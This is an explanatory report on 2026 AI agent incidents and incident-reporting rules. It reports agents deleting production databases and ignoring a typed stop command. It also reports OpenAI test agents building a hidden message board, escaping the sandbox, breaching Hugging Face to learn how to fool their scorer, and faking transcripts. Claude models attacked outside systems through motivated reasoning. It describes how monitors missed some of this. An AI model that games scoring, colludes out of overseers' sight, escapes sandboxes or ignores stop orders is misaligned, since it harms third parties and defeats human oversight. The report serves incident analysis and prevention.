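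Testing a backup means restoring it before anyone needs it. One trial restore would have shown Lemkin that the agent was wrong about the rollback. PocketOS needed a copy outside Railway because a single command could remove the backups it relied on. Recovery is not always complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

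A stop switch should end the agent's process or cancel its credentials, because typing "stop" only adds another instruction. Crane recounts a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

What the supplier sells determines how much of this a customer should have to arrange. Replit advertised its service as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted it to people with no coding skills, who can't be expected to ask whether testing and production share a database. Replit was in a better position to separate them, though The Stack was sceptical of Lemkin, who had believed the agent over the documentation. PocketOS is a software company, so it bears more responsibility for the token in its files and for having no recent backup elsewhere.

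### What the later products still allow

Within days Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit then launched the separate databases and the planning mode, according to blog posts quoted by PulseAugur. The agent also gained access to Replit's documentation, which should improve its advice about recovery.

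Replit now states that its agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Some routes to data loss remain:

- The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the owner fails to confirm the rename, the data in it is lost. An owner who can't read database changes may approve one without understanding it.
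- An app can use a database from another company. Replit's restriction applies to the production database that it manages, so it presumably doesn't protect an outside one whose password the agent can read.
- Some copied apps and their published versions shared one database under an older system, which Replit shut down only on 8 June 2026.
- Customers can restore production data to any second in the past seven days by default, but Replit lets them cut this to six hours or switch it off.

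Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Administrators can block other team members from certain actions, but the two policies available at the time of the review covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Railway also offers AI tools a dedicated connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of commands. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it can't "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way in, and the agent at PocketOS got past Railway's safeguards by finding another. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the work is unfinished.

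### Incident response inside the agent

When an agent causes an incident, the Coalition for Secure AI advises disabling its tools. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, take almost the opposite approach and have the agent use its tools to repair the damage. Their system works as follows:

1. A developer writes rules in plain English. Each names a tool, a condition that counts as an incident, and the steps for dealing with it.
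2. After the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent actions and judges whether a condition holds.
3. If one does, the agent follows the rule's steps to contain the damage and restore a safe state, then abandons its original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. In later tasks, AIR blocks any plan that matches it before a tool runs.

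In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under the rule, the agent deletes the copy and looks for others. The new rule then blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one operated a web browser. They left out tasks in which the agent refused or failed to cause the intended harm, and judged the results by hand. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

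| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

All the rates exceed 90%, but the perfect repair score for code covers only seven of the 25 categories. The researchers treated the other 445 incidents, 78% of the total, as beyond repair. These include eight deletions of sensitive files. AIR detected all eight and produced rules to prevent a repeat, but it couldn't restore the files. To restore the data at PocketOS, it would likewise have needed a backup the agent could reach.

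AIR might have helped Lemkin more, because his data was recoverable. It could have included a rule to restore the last checkpoint, so the agent would not have had to work out whether a rollback was possible. Written repair steps helped in the tests. Without them, the share of detected incidents that were repaired fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the home and 35 in the browser. That is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a business running 1,000 tasks a day could lose up to 35 of them to false alarms, and some of AIR's repairs might delete things the business wanted. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so many of them tested AIR on incomplete work. The researchers ran no safe tasks with the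 code agent, the type most like Replit's and Cursor's.

Safe tasks also took about 1.4 times as long with AIR's checks, going from 27 to 40 seconds in the home and from 65 to 91 seconds in the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks only after commands that look risky, or having a smaller model run them in parallel.

As AIR added rules, the code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three runs through the same 100 tasks. This shows that AIR can learn from a known set of tasks, but not how many useful actions the accumulated rules would block in an office, where copying a system file may be part of an ordinary backup.

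Production is also harder because nobody knows in advance which incidents will happen. The researchers wrote their rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. Lemkin didn't know that his test database was the live one, so he would have had little reason to write a rule about it. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead of the researchers, detection for the code agent fell to about 85%, and some rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

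AIR also relies on the agent to recognise its own mistake. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after an error and sometimes make it worse. If the agent at PocketOS really misidentified the volume as staging, it might have repeated the mistake when checking the result. Xiao and colleagues propose that agents report their confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person, but this would help only if the agent reported low confidence when it was wrong.

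## Safety tests that breached other companies' systems in 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into organisations that had no part in the tests, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS had damaged the data of businesses that used them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in January.

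### Why companies test models with the safeguards off

Before a company releases a model, it needs to know how much damage a skilled attacker could do with it. OpenAI measures this partly with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's products contain classifiers that block this kind of work, so the company turns them off during the test to estimate the most that the model can do. It then uses the result to decide which safeguards the public version needs. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities in much the same way.

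Without the product's safeguards, safety depends heavily on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems. OpenAI put a lot of pressure on the sandbox by launching tens of thousands of agents and letting some of them work for days. Some tasks may also have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

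A hacking test needs a model that is willing to hack, but testers can keep some other protections in place. For example, a system prompt can tell an agent to leave other systems alone while it attacks its assigned target. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product's system prompt and harness could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI doesn't say how these protections affected the agents' scores.

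OpenAI already used monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert staff. They covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The need for accurate scores doesn't explain this gap, because such a monitor would not change a score unless someone acted on its alert.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Agents in OpenAI's sandbox could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages through the store. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

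OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report show what people knew at each stage:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone else |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to an ExploitGym test. They saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
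| 5 July | Artifactory had failed late the night before. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, but their leaders were unaware of the message board and its significance | They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Staff had closed the weakness they knew about | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
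| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

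The decision to let the test continue on 27 June is the hardest to understand, because the on-call staff had already traced the alert to the right test and seen two of the behaviours that later made the breach possible. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One possible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. OpenAI also doesn't say whom the staff advised or who had the final say. The researchers running the test, the on-call staff and the security leaders might all have been able to stop it, and each group may have assumed that the decision belonged to another. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart avoids this problem by making the incident commander accountable for switching a model off.

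On 5 July the responders did well by ordinary security standards. They preserved the storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the next day. But they treated the event as a break-in through a software flaw. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, and it did not change the agents' tendency to build one. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the later attack had trained during the period when agents could use the board and reach the internet. Less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents were on the internet again, and 16 hours later they had a new message board. In terms of the old NIST cycle, OpenAI had contained the incident and restored the service without removing the cause.

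About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face could protect its own servers but had to rely on OpenAI to stop the agents.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, and gained administrator control of a cluster of servers. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

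In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own network. But a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had discovered the breach at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had detected, stopped and disclosed before that alert.

### Who can stop a test now

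OpenAI's public post of 26 August concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, puts it more weakly and writes that they "could have". Both blame poor coordination as well as technical faults, and the company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, to its existing incident plan. It has four main parts:

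- **Severity triggers.** A framework will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised communication between agents, and the response each severity level requires.
- **Required teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will settle in advance who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.
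- **A time limit.** The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The time limit is the most useful change because a test with a severe alert must now stop unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have helped then only if the alert had received the top severity level, and an alert about network scanning during a hacking test might not have. In late August, OpenAI was still developing the severity framework. The decision rights could matter as much as the time limit, but OpenAI hasn't published the job titles of the people who hold them.

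Thirty minutes may also be too long once an attack has begun. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from one of its servers. OpenAI is therefore building software that ends a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut down tests automatically.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors with the behaviour in this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would handle a different incident.

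If a monitor wrongly gave its top severity level to one run in 10,000, a test with 30,000 runs would page staff by mistake about three times. Each false alarm could pause the test while staff read a transcript that might be millions of words long. That still seems less disruptive than what followed in July, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August.

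### What OpenAI's account left out

From the start, OpenAI faced demands for more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

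OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published on 26 August, omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's postmortem of 29 July includes code and evidence from its systems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. It describes part of the prompt, which told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. Without the full prompt, readers still can't check whether OpenAI told the agents to stay away from outside systems.

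The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs without the attack.

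OpenAI's 26 August post also describes this, but its technical report still emphasises the search for solutions. The distinction matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive.

OpenAI and METR disagree more seriously about the logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found faked results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These were small, obvious experiments, and METR saw no sign that agents had erased their earlier actions, though it couldn't rule this out. Their accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Any postmortem of an agent's behaviour depends on its logs, so a company needs to keep them where the agent can't change them.

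Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its response from the investigation. The investigators therefore couldn't assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings, but the public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions.

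The volume of data was a further limit, because METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. Staff who have 30 minutes to assess an alert may face the same problem.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. A LessWrong commenter, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argues that nobody should call a report independent when the company can redact it and withdraw future access. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected concern about discouraging companies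 from inviting investigators in future.

The criticism is fair about the scope but less convincing about the findings, since METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive and documented tampering that OpenAI had played down. METR also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text acknowledges.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish the facts of an incident, including which models were involved and which safeguards were active. METR also wants investigators to ask how training produced the behaviour, whether it is part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered none of these last three questions.

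### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday it had identified three breaches. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July but did not explain why it waited over the weekend. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

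All three breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, the red-teaming company whose employees helped write the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues. The prompts gave Claude a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
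- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 10% would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six.

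The July review missed a breach as well. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found no other cases as serious as the four.

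### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July post, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. The company argued that Claude believed it was in a simulation because it had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic also found the research model's decision to stop somewhat reassuring.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported two more alignment faults. The models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, which the company called motivated reasoning, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

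In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic said it now considered these faults more serious than the milder versions it had reported in earlier models. It also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is likewise weak evidence of its internal state.

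Anthropic later tested its explanation by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they were given. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This is fairly strong evidence that the original run's reasoning was biased, though it can't show exactly what the model represented internally.

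Anthropic used the same method on the research model, whose decision to stop its attack had seemed like good news in July. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so that decision may have been luck. The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to a database, but no deletion.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures, since one partner built all the tests. The case for this is good, because Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But a bad setup can't explain everything, since the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in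 a test where the institute had deliberately given the model access.

Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

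To its credit, Anthropic published within a week of finding the first breaches, much faster than it had explained the faults in Claude Code, and later corrected itself in public. But its first report could have described what the models did and left open why they did it, especially since the early explanation was favourable to the company.

METR will also investigate Anthropic's incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can examine transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

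### Rules for safer tests

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until the testers agreed to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. The practices would have helped to different degrees in the two companies' incidents:

| Practice | Anthropic's incidents | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Block internet access by default, and check the block before every test | Would have prevented them, in Anthropic's view | Not enough, because agents used unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to reach |
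| Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision | Would probably have exposed the open connection | Might have found some of those flaws |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Might have helped, since two of the July cases began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target | Would have removed many of the tasks that led agents to the message board |
| State what the model may and may not touch | Probably useful for Opus 4.7, less so for Mythos 5 | Doubtful, because many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway |
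| Monitor continuously, alert a person and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope | Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour | More than a day's warning, by OpenAI's estimate |

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as factual claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

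Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these practices because it doesn't depend on predicting how an agent will escape, but it can still fail. Anthropic tested another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, on the three July incidents. It missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that also checks network traffic would have evidence that the model's explanations can't change.

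Agents also need a way to stop a task. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing, but OpenAI does not mention any way they could have alerted staff. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

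## Laws and agreements on reporting AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to publish their accounts of the 2026 breaches and what to put in them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York remove part of that choice by requiring some AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority, usually within days. But these laws cover few companies and define incidents narrowly, so a company can have a bad failure and not have to report it.

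### Who must report what

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers incident reporting by providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". It requires these companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, specifies the number of days.

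| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
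| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
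| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended to July 2026, a provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A provider may therefore have to report a fault it hasn't yet reproduced, but it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

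Article 73 also bars investigators from altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Because the rule concerns investigations, it presumably allows an urgent rollback, but a company would be wise to save the faulty version before replacing it.

California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four kinds of critical safety incident:

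- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

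Only the last kind can occur without harm. New York adopted the same definition, replacing one that depended on 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The breach at Hugging Face shows how much reporting duties depend on how a law defines an incident. The breach caused no known death or injury, so under California's law it would probably count only if the agents' attempts to fool the scoring software amounted to the fourth kind of incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the breach was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The EU definition requires actual harm, so an agent's escape from its sandbox might not qualify if it damaged nothing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

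### A duty in force with little to apply to

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Legislators rushed through an amendment to postpone them, and it took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

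The list of postponed provisions doesn't include Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the reporting duty in Article 73 seems to apply to almost nothing before December 2027, even though it formally takes effect earlier.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act generally covers that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies that build on language models often swap one model for another, and they may disagree with regulators about whether a swap counts as a significant design change.

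The amendment also sends more reports to the AI Office in Brussels. Reports generally go there, within the same time limits, if one company makes both the model and the product built on it, or if the product is part of a very large online platform. The office can order these companies to give it access to their systems and to keep the data it needs, which could include conversations they would otherwise delete.

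### The White House accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.)

Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Microsoft is not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

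These deadlines cover how companies organise themselves, not when they report incidents. They could still help. For example, an auditor might have asked OpenAI in advance who had the authority to stop a test. But auditors hired by a company normally report to that company, so the public may learn little from the audits. The deadlines are also promises, so a company that misses one doesn't break the law.

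### A leak and a wrong dose

Suppose that in 2027 the fictional pharmacy replaces its chatbot with a support agent that can look up orders. The pharmacy is in the EU and rents the agent's model, which has systemic risk, from an AI company that has signed the code of practice. On Monday 1 March a faulty update goes live. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday a customer calls to say that the agent has shown him other people's orders. On Thursday a hospital reports that it has admitted a child whose father followed the agent's advice and gave an adult dose. The pharmacy tells the AI company about both problems on Monday 8 March.

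| Rule | Leaked orders | Wrong dose | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The pharmacy must tell the data protection authority | Doesn't apply | 72 hours, from Tuesday 3 p.m. to Friday 3 p.m. |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably doesn't apply, because customer support isn't a high-risk use | The same | None |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The AI company may have to report, if its model was involved | The AI company probably has to report | 15 days, from 8 to 23 March |
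| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Don't apply | Don't apply | None |
| White House accord | No reporting deadline | The same | None |

The pharmacy's only certain deadline is for reporting the leak. Medicine orders reveal people's health, so the pharmacy probably also has to warn the affected customers. None of these rules requires it to report the child's hospitalization, which most people would consider the worse outcome.

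The AI company probably has to report the child's injury, but the deadline starts to run only when it learns that its model was involved. None of these rules requires the pharmacy to tell it, and if the pharmacy had stayed silent, the AI company would have had no deadline. Even after hearing of the leak, the AI company might argue that the pharmacy gave the agent too much access to the order database and that the model was not at fault.

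California's 24-hour limit applies only to critical safety incidents, so it probably doesn't cover a product that is giving users dangerous dosing advice. One injured child is not a catastrophe as the law defines it, and a support agent's wrong answer is hard to describe as loss of control.

The result could change in August 2028 if the pharmacy advertised the agent as a source of personal dosing advice, because the agent might then count as a medical device. For such devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the medical device rules cover other harms. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations as an example of such a breach in financial services. If the same reasoning holds for health, the pharmacy would report the leak under the AI Act and the injury under the medical device rules, possibly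 to a different authority. A leak that harmed people in several countries might also be a widespread infringement, which the pharmacy would have to report within two days.

### What companies do after a public incident

Reports to authorities are mostly confidential, so researchers work from incidents that reach the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, first posted in March 2026 and since revised, is the largest study of what happens after an incident. It uses one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

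The language model GPT-5-mini read each article and listed what anyone had done in response to the incident. It found no response, or no AI incident, in 2,803 articles. It then labelled almost all the others with up to five of 32 kinds of response. The researchers started from an MIT list of 23 kinds and added nine, such as lawsuits, compensation and denial, because the MIT list covers measures that an organisation plans for itself.

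Investigation was the most common response, with 2,250 of the 6,893 classified entries, or about 33%. The other shares differed between the three collections:

| Response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can combine several of these. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, while saying it believed it was complying with the law.

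To check the labels, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices. Their labels overlapped with each other's by 66%, and the model's labels overlapped with theirs by 76% and 81%. This suggests the model labels about as consistently as a person would. But the two people worked from the model's list of responses, so they couldn't catch anything it had missed or misread in the articles. In a separate check of 100 articles, another AI model judged 86.7% of the 375 listed responses to be faithful to the source. Most of the errors were missing hedges or attributions, which can make a company's claim look like an established fact.

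The study also counts announcements as responses without testing whether anyone carried them out, so it can't show whether other companies kept their promises to fix problems better than xAI did.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and they help people who write tests or laws anticipate harms they would otherwise overlook. The AI Incident Database modeled its identifiers on those used in the CVE catalogue of security flaws and the US database of aviation accidents. Unlike those two databases, it depends mostly on news reports and public submissions.

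Public databases miss most of what engineers do because retraining, changes to monitoring and internal decisions rarely produce a news article, whereas lawsuits and fines often do. Slow or degraded service, which was common in Microsoft's internal records, seldom makes the news either. Denial is probably undercounted too, because a company that stays silent gives reporters little to write about.

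The databases also can't show how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many incidents stay private. Suppose one company has 100 incidents in a year and five become public, while another has 20 and ten become public. The second company will look twice as bad in the databases, though it had far fewer incidents. A rising total may mean more failures, more users or more journalists covering AI. It may also mean that people are submitting more incidents, which the AI Incident Database encourages by ranking contributors on a leaderboard.

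Different definitions make the totals even harder to compare. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Some events appear in more than one collection, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* did not remove these duplicates. The collections also differ in content, with GPT-5-mini finding nothing to record in 35% of the OECD's entries, compared with 5% of the AI Incident Database's.

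### Gaps in monitoring and report forms

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues studied what happens before an incident reaches an authority or a database. They compared definitions, databases and three proposed report forms, and read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers to see how each company monitors its products after release.

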